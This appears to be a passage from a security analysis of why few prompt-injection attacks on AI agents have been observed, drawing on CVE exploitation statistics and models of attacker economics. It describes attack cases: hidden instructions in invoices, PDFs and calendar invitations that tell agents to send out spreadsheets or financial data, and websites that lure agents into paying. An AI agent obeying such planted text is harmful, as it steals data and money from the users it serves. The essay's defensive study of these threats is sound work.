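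The exploits that criminals sold were a much better guide to real attacks than researchers' demonstrations were. Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of the flaws in exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made attacks that criminals sell to each other. It had seen attacks on only 4% of flaws that had published proof-of-concept code but were not in a kit, and on 2% of flaws with neither. If demonstrations predict attacks on AI agents just as poorly, a video of planted text making an agent open the shutters in a flat is weak evidence that criminals will soon use the technique.

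Few known software flaws get public exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 CVEs over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. It estimates that about 4.1% of CVEs get such code within a year. When code is published, the median delay is two days, though a few late cases raise the mean to 91. Attackers don't always need public code, since only 393 of the 1,277 flaws that Symantec listed as exploited were in the public exploit collection that Allodi and Massacci used.

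More recent figures for the exploited share are even lower. Tenable's *cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* counted 63,862 CVEs from January 2024 to September 2025 and found documented exploitation of 314. Garrity looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers found with the help of AI, 14 of which had confirmed exploitation.

| Source | Flaws | Evidence of exploitation | Exploited share |
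|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | 192,035 published by the end of 2022 | Attempts that network sensors recorded over six and a half years | 6.4% |
| Allodi and Massacci | 49,599 in the US national database | Attacks that Symantec identified | 2.6% |
| Tenable | 63,862 published from January 2024 to September 2025 | Documented active exploitation | 0.5% |
| Garrity | 1,061 found with the help of AI | Confirmed exploitation on VulnCheck's list | 1.3% |

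The highest share is about 13 times the lowest. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how long people watched for exploits and what they accepted as evidence. Any single exploitation rate depends on these choices, but exploited flaws are a small minority under every definition used here.

### How soon attacks begin, and what AI has changed

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which the firm first recorded evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. For 116 of them, the evidence dated from the day the CVE was published or earlier. Another 75 followed within a month, and 156 more within a year. The other 148 had been public for more than a year, and 55 of those for more than four years.

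The median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Other measurements suggest that attackers are much faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates that the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 7 days before it in 2025. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from another firm, Rapid7.

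These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because Google counts from the release of the patch, VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE, and the firms probably track different flaws. All the figures cover only exploited flaws. Attackers will probably never use a typical new flaw, so an average of minus 7 days doesn't mean that they will reach it within a week.

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Microsoft used to publish about 100 security advisories a month, but *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

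Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, found that the number of CVEs had risen by 105% in a year, but additions to the known-exploited list had risen by only 37%. Attackers had used only three of September's 975 Microsoft flaws when Dontje wrote about them in October. That was early to judge, since more than half of the flaws on VulnCheck's list took over a month to show any sign of exploitation. But even if the number triples, it will still be less than 1% of the September flaws.

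Garrity divides the number of newly exploited flaws by the number of new CVEs and gets 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Many of the newly exploited flaws are old, so this ratio isn't the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. The website Zero Day Clock tracks both counts but deliberately doesn't divide one by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the CVE count would have grown even if researchers had found no more flaws than before.

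AI may also be helping attackers exploit the few flaws they choose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that by the end of August Google had counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a patched program with the old version, work out what the patch fixed, and attack people who haven't installed it. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within a week. Google doesn't say that these attackers used AI.

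### What a quiet year says about a flaw

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw that may or may not be real. If it is real, there is a 5% chance that anyone will ever see attackers exploit it, and if it isn't, there is no chance. A year passes and nobody reports an attack.

On VulnCheck's list, 347 of the 495 flaws, or about 70%, showed evidence of exploitation within a year of publication. A real flaw therefore has a chance of 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5%, of visible exploitation in its first year, and a 96.5% chance of a quiet one. An imaginary flaw is certain to have a quiet year. The likelihood ratio in favour of the flaw being imaginary is

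1/0.965 ≈ 1.04.

Someone who was 50% sure that the flaw was real should now be 49.1% sure, and someone who was 90% sure should be 89.7% sure. Waiting longer would barely lower these figures, because even if nobody ever sees an attack, the likelihood ratio only reaches 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A single working demonstration of the flaw would be far stronger evidence than any number of years without an observed attack.

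The quiet year is more informative about future attacks. Of 1,000 real flaws like this one, 50 will eventually show signs of exploitation, 35 of them in the first year. Of the 965 with a quiet first year, 15 will show signs later, so the chance of ever seeing an attack on one of them has dropped from 5% to 1.6%. A company with many patches to install can reasonably leave such a flaw until later, even though it has learned almost nothing about whether the flaw exists.

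The 70% figure is probably too high, because a surge in new CVEs has made recent flaws an unusually large part of VulnCheck's list. If more attacks come after the first year, a first year without observed attacks is even weaker evidence.

An absence of observed attacks is more informative when it covers many flaws than when it covers one. Johann Rehberger's first fifteen reports in August 2025 all concerned real weaknesses in AI products. If each had the 3.5% chance of an observed attack within a year used here for an average software flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of seeing no attack on any of them in that year would be 59% (0.965¹⁵). It would take about 84 such flaws to bring that chance down to 5%. A year without observed attacks after a couple of dozen demonstrations is therefore about what we would expect from the record of ordinary software, even if every demonstration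 was sound.

### Where the comparison breaks down

That calculation treats a prompt injection demonstration as if it were an average CVE, which overstates how similar they are. A CVE describes one defect, and anyone who installs the patch is safe from it. Patching is often slow. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days even for flaws that attackers are known to use. But the number of vulnerable machines falls over time as patches are installed.

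Prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general. A developer can patch one route to harm much like an ordinary software flaw, for instance by stopping a coding agent from editing its own settings file, but the model will still tend to follow planted text. Retraining can make this tendency much weaker, as the improvement in computer use from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 showed, but users can't assume any version has eliminated it.

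For this reason, we can't safely apply the second result of the worked example to AI agents. A first year without attacks on an ordinary flaw is reassuring partly because people are patching it, which leaves fewer targets. But the number of people who use AI agents may be growing, and the weakness carries over from one model to the next, though its strength varies. A year without attacks on agents therefore gives less reason to expect another than it would for an ordinary flaw.

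The 5% figure doesn't transfer either, because it is an average over a huge and varied catalogue of vulnerabilities. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that exploitation concentrates in a small, high-impact subset of CVEs. A weakness in every widely used language model looks more like the flaw in Log4j, logging software that programmers had built into a great many programs. Attackers exploited that flaw on a vast scale after its disclosure in 2021, while many companies were still trying to find out whether they used Log4j.

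Attackers also exploit flaws more often when ready-made attacks are available. In December 2022, sensors recorded attempts against about 4% of all CVEs, but against 60.5% of those with a module in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of working exploits. Some of that difference must arise because toolkit authors choose flaws that attackers already favour. Planted text resembles a toolkit module in that it is easy to copy and needs no programming. But it also has to be adapted to a particular agent and task, which makes it more like the proof-of-concept code that criminals mostly ignored in Allodi and Massacci's data. The small number of known attacks on agents is surprising if the toolkit is the better comparison, but roughly what one should expect if proof-of-concept code is.

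A version of EPSS for prompt injection might settle this, but nobody has the data to build one. Jacobs and colleagues trained EPSS on records of attacks against thousands of separate flaws. The records for agents consist of one well-documented compromise, at Cline, and a collection of planted texts that agents may never have read.

EPSS and CISA's list both count failed attempts as exploitation, and by that standard attackers have already exploited prompt injection. Confirmed successes remain rare, but the software catalogues don't measure how often attempts succeed, so they can't show whether s is low for agents. For example, an attack on an unpatched computer may work nearly every time even if attackers only ever try to exploit one flaw in 16.

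For the first half of 2026, Garrity lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including the agent software OpenClaw. His main example is Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, where attackers broke in through two software flaws, stole passwords or access keys, and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. This shows that attackers are interested in the systems around AI models, but they can break into such systems without persuading a model to do anything, so these counts don't show how often attackers manipulate the models themselves.

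In AI agents, as in ordinary software, a lack of observed attacks is very poor evidence about whether a weakness is real. Attackers leave most real software flaws alone, including most of the severe ones, so their apparent neglect of prompt injection needn't mean that it doesn't work. The long delay since researchers first described the problem isn't especially reassuring either. Greshake and colleagues published their attacks on Bing's chat service about three years before the Cline compromise, and one in nine of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 had been public for longer than that before anyone saw an attack.

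## What attackers stand to gain

Criminals leave most software flaws alone, often because something else pays better. They may be leaving AI agents alone for the same reason. That would undermine the second premise of the argument that few exploits mean agents are robust, which is that capable attackers have tried often. If hijacking agents pays badly, few people will have made a serious attempt, and the small number of observed exploits is weak evidence about what would happen if more people did.

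### When an attack pays

A criminal who is only after money should attack agents when

N × s × G − C > A.

Here N is the number of agents the attack reaches, s is the share of attempts that succeed, G is the average amount the criminal keeps from each success, and C is the cost of the campaign. A is the profit from the best other use of the same time and money, such as phishing (tricking people with fake messages) or buying stolen passwords.

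Suppose a fraudster spends £2,000 sending fake invoices to 10,000 small firms like Marta's. (The numbers are invented.) At 100 of the firms, an agent reads the invoices and can change suppliers' bank details, and it obeys a planted instruction 5% of the time. The fraudster gets five account numbers changed. Banks block or reverse many of the resulting payments, so he keeps an average of £600 per success and makes a profit of £1,000. If he writes the invoices to fool people instead, one firm in 500 pays and he makes a profit of £10,000. He therefore ignores the agents, even though they are fragile.

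Now suppose firms let their agents send suppliers direct payments that no bank can reverse, and the attacker's average gain from a hijacked agent rises to £3,000.

| | People | Agents, low payoff | Agents, high payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets reached | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Successes | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain per success | £600 | £600 | £3,000 |
| Cost | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
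| Profit | £10,000 | £1,000 | £13,000 |

Attacking agents is now the better business, although they are no easier to hijack than before. Rearranging the rule gives the success rate above which an attack on agents pays:

s > (A + C)/(N × G).

This threshold is 20% with the low payoff and 4% with the high one. With the low payoff, the fraudster would have ignored even agents that obeyed him 15% of the time. His lack of interest shows at most that s is below 20%, and only if he knows its value.

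He may not have to choose, though, because he could put a demand aimed at people and a hidden instruction aimed at agents in the same invoice at almost no extra cost. The main drawback is that hidden text can trigger email filters. If they blocked a quarter of his invoices as a result, he would lose five human victims, worth £3,000, and gain less than that from the agents. The invoice fraud campaign that Sublime reported in October 2026 included prompt injection, so at least one group of fraudsters seems to have thought it worthwhile.

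Researchers mostly measure s, but the other quantities can matter more. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that a criminal must choose victims, break in and turn the access into money, and that the income from successful attacks must also cover the cost of failed ones. Turning access into money is often the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive a stolen payment and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two payments, so the supply of mules limits theft long before the supply of stolen passwords does.

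A hijacked agent isn't automatically worth much money, because access alone can sell for very little. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers. If each of the roughly 4,000 downloads of the tampered Cline package had reached a different computer, access to all of them would have sold for $400 to $720 at those prices. Programmers' computers may hold keys to other companies' systems, which would make the computers worth more to a buyer who knew how to use those keys.

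Attackers who tailor their attacks also have trouble choosing victims. From outside, Marta's firm looks the same whether or not an agent handles her invoices. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among the rest. Sending everyone the same text avoids this problem, but defenders notice mass attacks quickly. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) concludes that attackers who spend effort on each victim need victims whose value is visible and far above average. A company that advertises an AI agent with power to issue refunds would fit that description better than Marta's firm.

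### Why careless people often escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why most internet users come to so little harm. They cite a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords, but also estimates that attackers hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. These figures conflict with the saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link, which implies that nearly everyone should be a victim.

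Their answer is that the saying describes one attacker who is determined to get one victim. A mass attacker picks one method and uses it on a whole crowd. His expected profit is

(1 − q) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N),

where pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what he gains if so, and the sum runs over all N users he attacks. C(N) is the cost of reaching them, and q is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud. What matters to him is the total across the crowd. A few very easy victims don't make the attack worthwhile if he can't tell who they are.

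For example, criminals may earn very little by attacking bank customers who use their dog's name as a password, even though the practice sounds reckless. Suppose 1% of customers do it, a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers, and it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on one customer in a million. If 100 criminals try this, they all break into the same accounts and must share the money. With $100 in each account, each criminal can expect to make a ten-thousandth of a cent per customer attacked.

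People with poor security benefit from everyone else's good security. If 98 of every 100 email agents resist planted text and two always obey it, an attacker who can't tell them apart will succeed only 2% of the time. He may decide that this is too low and leave all 100 alone. The owners of the two vulnerable agents would then see no exploits and might well conclude that their agents are robust.

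Florêncio and Herley show that low returns could explain the missing attacks, but they didn't measure what attacks cost criminals. They also exclude attackers who want something other than money or who want one particular victim, and a lack of mass theft is no evidence that such people have stayed away. A foreign intelligence service could spend months on a single ministry's agent, and the person who attacked Cline apparently made nothing from it.

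An unprofitable attack can also become profitable. Florêncio and Herley argued that a stolen Facebook password rarely leads to a bank account, because a thief would need an automatic way to find the right bank and username. People were already reusing passwords then, and criminals have since automated a related attack, credential stuffing, in which software tries stolen email addresses and passwords on many other sites.

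### Attackers who avoid new work

Criminals may put off learning a new technique even when it would be profitable. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) treat an attacker as someone deciding when to invest in a new exploit. Developing one has a large initial cost, and the attacker's existing tools keep earning money as long as enough people remain vulnerable to them.

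The decision is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose an attacker's old tools work on a share v of the N computers he can reach, a new exploit would raise that share to w, and each hijacked computer earns him G. The new exploit is worth developing if

N × G × (w − v) > F,

where F is the cost of developing it. With a million computers in reach at 14 cents each, about the middle of the prices Herley cites, raising the share from 30% to 35% brings in $7,000. If patches cut the old tools' share to 10%, the same exploit brings in $35,000. The new exploit hasn't improved, but the old tools have stopped working so well.

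The full model predicts that mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested this on Symantec's records of attacks against more than a million real computers, and the published version reports that the data supported all three predictions. An earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit typically lasted two years before another replaced it. It also found that the rate at which new exploits arrived depended on how often the software was updated, not on how long attackers had known about a flaw.

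If these attackers are typical, publishing another demonstration of prompt injection against AI agents won't do much to make criminals adopt it. They will adopt it when their current methods stop paying. Proofpoint, a security firm that monitors criminal forums, similarly speculates in its July 2026 report *Notes from Underground* that attackers have little reason to change their methods while "targeting people" still works so well. If a company trained its staff to spot every fake invoice, attackers might then send more of them to its agents.

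These findings have two limitations. Symantec's records, like other sensor data, miss unfamiliar attacks. The model also describes mass attackers, whereas the groups that exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within days of its disclosure were clearly willing to do new work.

It is also unclear how large F is for prompt injection. Writing the text seems cheap. In the Gray Swan competition, competitors carried out 8,648 successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 per attack. But they didn't have to find victims or launder money. For a criminal, most of the cost probably comes from learning which agents firms use, what those agents can do, and how to profit from attacking them.

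### Adversarial examples as a precedent

Machine learning has a similar precedent in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Changing a single pixel can make an image classifier give an absurd answer, and similar changes can make a malware detector pass a malicious file as safe. Researchers have produced such attacks for more than a decade and defences remain poor, yet criminals seem to have made little use of them.

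In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris looked for real attacks on AI systems. They started with a public catalogue, removed cases that were poorly documented or needed no machine learning, and added some well-known research papers. Of the eight cases they discuss, only one involved criminals stealing money. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition system, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Most of the others came from academics or from security researchers who reported the flaw to the company.

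Raff and colleagues attribute the shortage of observed attacks mainly to easier alternatives. A criminal can hide malware without studying the detector by using packing, a cheap and widely available way to scramble a file. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can edit the medical record more easily than the scan. Many laboratory attacks also assume that the attacker has a full copy of the model. In one experiment they cite, attacks that always worked with full knowledge of the model worked at most 33% of the time without it.

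*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism, using a published attack on a hospital system that looks for staff snooping in patients' records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who makes extra record requests to disguise a forbidden one. Even in its weaker form, the attack requires knowledge of nearly 25,000 requests a week, but Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. They complain that researchers start at the moment of exploitation and ignore everything an attacker must do first, such as probing the model undetected.

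The title of a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", sums up the point. Many laboratory attacks depend on calculating a gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would affect a model's answer. Raff and colleagues credit the paper with showing that researchers should judge attacks partly by what they cost the attacker.

Raff and colleagues conclude that many companies needn't pay for robust models. Their argument compares an ordinary model that is right a share a of the time with a robust one that is less accurate by z. Attacks make up a share p of all inputs. They always fool the ordinary model, but the robust one gets them wrong no more often than anything else. If every error costs the same, the two models are equally good when

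z = a × p.

If a model is 95% accurate and is attacked in 1% of cases, robustness can add at most 0.95 percentage points to its accuracy, and training for it costs extra.

The assumption about equal costs matters a great deal, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an error under attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point becomes

z = rpa/(1 − p + rp).

With r at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, a company could give up nearly 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. A diverted supplier payment may easily cost 100 times as much as a misread newsletter. Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for banks, governments and companies whose models other firms build on. They also expect that attacking models will eventually become the easiest route for attackers, as ordinary security improves.

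None of this implies that the models are robust. Raff and colleagues assume that ordinary models are easy to fool, and argue that most companies can accept this because few people will try. If AI agents are in the same position, the lack of observed exploits reflects attackers' priorities.

But the comparison with agents has serious weaknesses. An attacker can plant text by sending an email, without gradients, a copy of the model or inside knowledge. Raff and colleagues themselves classify attacks that manipulate a model's input as realistic when the attacker has only outside access. In one of their case studies, strings copied from harmless files made the Cylance antivirus program classify malware as safe. They think a robust model was one of the few workable defences there, because anyone could obtain the product and practise on it. Anyone can also obtain and practise on most commercial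 AI agents.

Criminals have long used crude adversarial examples, such as spam padded with innocent words. They have mostly ignored mathematical attacks, which take much more effort. Prompt injection takes little effort and needs only words, so the history of spam may be a better guide to its future than the history of altered images.

The record may be incomplete too, because the victims of malware that got past a detector may never find out why the detector failed.

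### Has robustness driven attackers away?

Robustness can itself remove the incentive to attack, because s is part of the decision rule. Low incentive is therefore not always a rival to robustness as an explanation for the small number of exploits. If attacks on agents nearly always fail, criminals will stop trying. The small number of attempts would then be a result of robustness, and the conclusion could be true even though the second premise was false.

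Payment card fraud shifted in a similar way after British banks replaced signatures with PINs. The PINs reduced fraud in shops, but fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and purchases made without the card present, where fraud rose sharply.

Whether a lack of attempts is evidence of robustness depends on how much a successful attack would have been worth. In the fake invoice example, attacks with the low payoff were worthwhile only if the success rate s was above 20%. The fraudster would have ignored both fragile agents, with a rate of 5%, and robust agents, with a rate of 0.1%, so his inactivity doesn't help us tell which kind he faced. With the high payoff, the threshold was 4%, so he would have attacked the fragile agents but not the robust ones. His inactivity would then be good evidence of robustness, provided that he knew roughly how often attacks succeed.

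Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security firm Sublime, rarely see the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines. They suggest that a "leading candidate" for the reason is that developers now build in defences from the start, which deters attackers and leads them to change tactics. Google's explanation is that attackers weigh effort against the likely gain, and that prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, while hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably.

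An agent's unreliability lowers s just as its resistance to attacks does. If an agent follows an attacker's instruction to send a file but attaches the wrong one, the attack fails even though the agent didn't resist it. This kind of protection is likely to disappear as agents improve. A more capable model could carry out planted instructions more reliably, so attacks could succeed more often even if the model tried to follow no more of them than its predecessor did.

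Robustness can deter attackers only if they have learned that attacks fail. They can't have learned this from the news, which reported successful demonstrations for years. If they learned it by trying, their serious attempts should have left traces, but Google's search of the web found few. Attackers deterred by robust agents would also be expected to move on to weaker ones, as card fraudsters moved on to foreign cash machines. Yet they did little with the many plainly fragile agents, including those whose makers didn't fix the flaws Rehberger found.

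The timing also fits Google's explanation better. Malicious text on the web increased over the winter of 2025–26, and fraudsters began targeting email agents in October 2026, after tests had shown large improvements in the robustness of some leading models. If robustness were the main thing holding attackers back, these improvements should have reduced their interest. Rising payoffs or falling costs would explain the increase more easily.

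Some attackers may still have been deterred. An attacker who tests his text on his own account and then gives up leaves no trace on the web, and this may well have happened with the best-defended products. The hidden newsletters and stories that Bertiger and Wescott found could mean that attackers switched from giving an AI orders to confusing it, but they are equally consistent with spammers doing what they have always done. Better evidence of deterrence would be a drop in attempts on one product soon after its safeguards improved, with a rise in attempts on its competitors. Bertiger and Wescott report nothing of that kind.

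For most agents up to early 2026, cost and low reward seem the more likely explanation for the lack of observed exploits. Testing that explanation requires independent evidence about the price of attacks, their payoffs and attackers' alternatives, and some of that evidence is now changing.

### Signs that the incentives are changing

Criminals have started to sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint found advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. One sample PDF looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contains an order to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, found nothing wrong with it. A sample calendar invitation contains instructions for the agent to upload financial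 data and then delete the instructions. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar even if they never accept it.

Researchers hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations at Black Hat in August 2025, and less than a year later criminals were offering a product based on a similar idea. A ready-made tool also reduces the upfront work that, according to Allodi and colleagues, makes attackers hesitate. A buyer who earned a few hundred dollars from one success would recover the monthly fee.

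An advertisement doesn't show that the tool works, however, or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process the instruction in the sample PDF, because of where it sits in the file. Proofpoint also sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in such threats. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, described the same tools in November, but the information comes from Proofpoint's July report, so the two reports count as one finding. Underhill also notes that Proofpoint hadn't established wide exploitation.

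Agents that can spend money are a bigger change, because they can remove the hardest step in Herley's account of cybercrime. A thief who persuades an agent to send cryptocurrency needs no money mule, and no bank can reverse the payment. The evidence that criminals have noticed this comes mainly from one security firm, Zscaler. Mascellino's news report and Zscaler's (2026) July roundup for executives are both based on the firm's own research, which found websites set up to get agents to buy a fake $3 licence.

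Three dollars is a small payment, but the attack can keep running without further effort. In Zscaler's test, agents using four of the 26 models paid. If agents on all 26 models visited the site equally often, and all could spend as freely as Zscaler's, the attacker would earn about 46 cents per visit and need about 2,200 visits to make $1,000. Those 46 cents are more than the 10 to 18 cents that a hijacked computer fetched in Herley's figures. Real agents seldom have an unlimited budget, so the true average is probably far lower. The average will rise if users give their agents more freedom to pay.

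Attacks are also getting easier to carry out. Google expects more and better injection attempts because criminals are automating their work with AI agents, while the agents they might hijack are becoming more capable and therefore more valuable. Cynthia Kaiser of the security firm Halcyon describes a surge in AI crime tools for sale on the dark web, though these tools are not necessarily meant for use against agents (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*).

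Automation also makes the alternatives to attacking agents more attractive. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a market for data that malware has copied from people's computers. An AI writes a profile of each victim, and buyers can search by job, employer and the systems the victim can get into. Herley thought the difficulty of finding valuable targets protected most people from tailored attacks, and these searchable profiles remove much of that difficulty. A criminal who can look up a firm's bookkeeper and buy her passwords has less need to hijack the firm's agent, even if hijacking it would be easy.

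## Limited deployment and how quiet periods end

An attack on agents is worthwhile only if it reaches enough of them, and in 2025 few people had an agent that could both read strangers' messages and act on them. Limited deployment could therefore explain why few exploits have been observed, even if agents were fragile. This explanation may soon stop applying, because companies are giving agents to more people and letting them do more. That is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that agents, attackers and tasks will stay much as they are.

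### Incidents per agent

Exposure has four parts: the number of agents in use, the amount of untrusted content each one reads, the powers it holds and the human approval it needs. The first two limit the number of attempts. If there are A agents, each reads c items from strangers in a year, and a share m of those items contain planted instructions, then

n = A × c × m.

What an agent is allowed to do, and whether a person must approve its actions, affect how often an attempted attack succeeds and how much harm follows. Marta's assistant couldn't have cost her £1,800 if it had only been able to draft replies.

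Suppose observers find two hijackings among 100,000 email agents in one year and two among a million agents in the next. If the agents do the same work and observers detect the same share of successful hijackings, the rate has fallen from 20 per million to 2 per million. If there were still 100,000 agents in the second year, two hijackings would show no improvement. The number of agents also matters when no hijackings are detected. By the rule of three, a year without any puts the upper bound on the rate at 30 per million for 100,000 agents, but 3 per million for a million agents.

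But the rate per agent can fall without agents becoming more robust. If attackers plant the same number of texts while the number of agents grows, m falls, and so does the rate.

Dividing infections by the number of machines in use can reverse a comparison between platforms. In April 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 600,000 Macs, while the Conficker worm had infected 7 million Windows PCs at its peak in 2009. Gruber (2012), who writes about Apple, quoted estimates that these were about 1% of all Macs and 0.7% of Windows machines. By those estimates, a Mac was more likely to be infected even though the Mac outbreak was about a twelfth of the size.

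### How many agents, and who checks them

Browsers built around an agent never caught on. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *OpenAI用1年时间证明，你并不用为AI换浏览器* (2026) put the combined market share of all AI browsers at under 1%, and reported that OpenAI closed its own, Atlas, on August 9, after 292 days. But OpenAI kept the agent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Browser Amid Major Changes* (2026) reported that the company would move some of Atlas's features into ChatGPT's desktop app and an extension for Google Chrome, which has about two-thirds of the browser market. Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026) explained that by October, ChatGPT's Work mode could send messages, fill in forms and download files in the user's open tabs.

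ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, up from 1 billion two months earlier. If 1% of them let it control a browser, there would be 12 million browser agents.

The available figure for email is older and less specific. *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* (Robb, 2025) cites Microsoft's count of almost 250,000 organisations using agents through its Copilot Studio, but this count includes agents of every kind. Robb also notes that some people let an assistant sort and acknowledge messages before they have seen them.

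The growth of coding agents is better documented. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025 and Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it.

Many of these users let the agent act without asking. The Decoder reported in February that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. When the agent does ask, users approve 97% of requests.

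Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't show how careful users are. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but a check that misses this many dangerous commands is still a weak safeguard.

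Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. Human approval is therefore becoming less common, which may make users safer.

### When criminals turned to the Mac

Macs had so little malware for so long that many owners thought them immune. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when Mac malware would become more common. A 2012 article on MacSurfer explains the equation he used.

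Let f be the Mac's share of all computers, and p the share of attacks that antivirus software stops on the others. O'Donnell assumed that Mac users had no antivirus software, that everyone else did, and that every hijacked computer was worth the same. An attack written for Macs then works on a share f of all computers, and an attack written for the rest works on a share (1 − f)(1 − p). Macs are the better target once

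f > (1 − f)(1 − p), which is the same as f > (1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Attacks stopped on other computers (p) | Mac share at which attackers should switch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

O'Donnell used 80%, so he expected trouble when Macs reached about a sixth of the market. His model treats Macs as defenceless, so below that threshold they are safe only because there are too few of them to be worth attacking. The security researcher Charlie Miller similarly called the Mac "safer, but less secure" and compared it to an unlocked farmhouse in the country, as SecurityWeek's *Don't panic over latest Mac malware story* recounts.

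Flashback came early, when the Mac's market share was about 11%, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software having become better than he had assumed, which made Windows a poorer target. In a test that March, the weakest product detected 93.1% of malware samples and the best detected 99.7%. At 93% detection, the threshold is a market share of 6.5%, which Macs had passed years before.

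This explanation fits the outbreak only loosely. Criminals should have switched sooner if the threshold was 6.5%, and should have preferred Macs almost from the start if the detection rate was 99.7%. A small change in p moves the predicted date by years, so it is easy to pick a value that fits after the fact. O'Donnell acknowledged that he had left out the effort of learning to write malware for a new system, which would delay the switch.

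Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, objects that O'Donnell takes market share as given, when users may avoid a platform that attackers favour. In Arce's model, the ratio of two platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. He puts Windows at 91% of the PC market and Macs at 7.5%, so the model implies that an attack on a Mac would be about 147 times as likely to succeed as one on a Windows PC. That is hard to believe, so people presumably chose their computers mainly for reasons other than security.

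Flashback didn't lead to a surge in Mac malware either. MacDailyNews' *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (2015) quoted an analyst who said that all the Mac malware ever seen amounted to less than an hour's worth of Windows malware. There were about 12 Windows PCs for every Mac, which is far too few to explain that gap. The availability of tools explains some of it. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that Windows malware had been on sale for years, while there was no real market for Mac malware, so attackers had to build their own.

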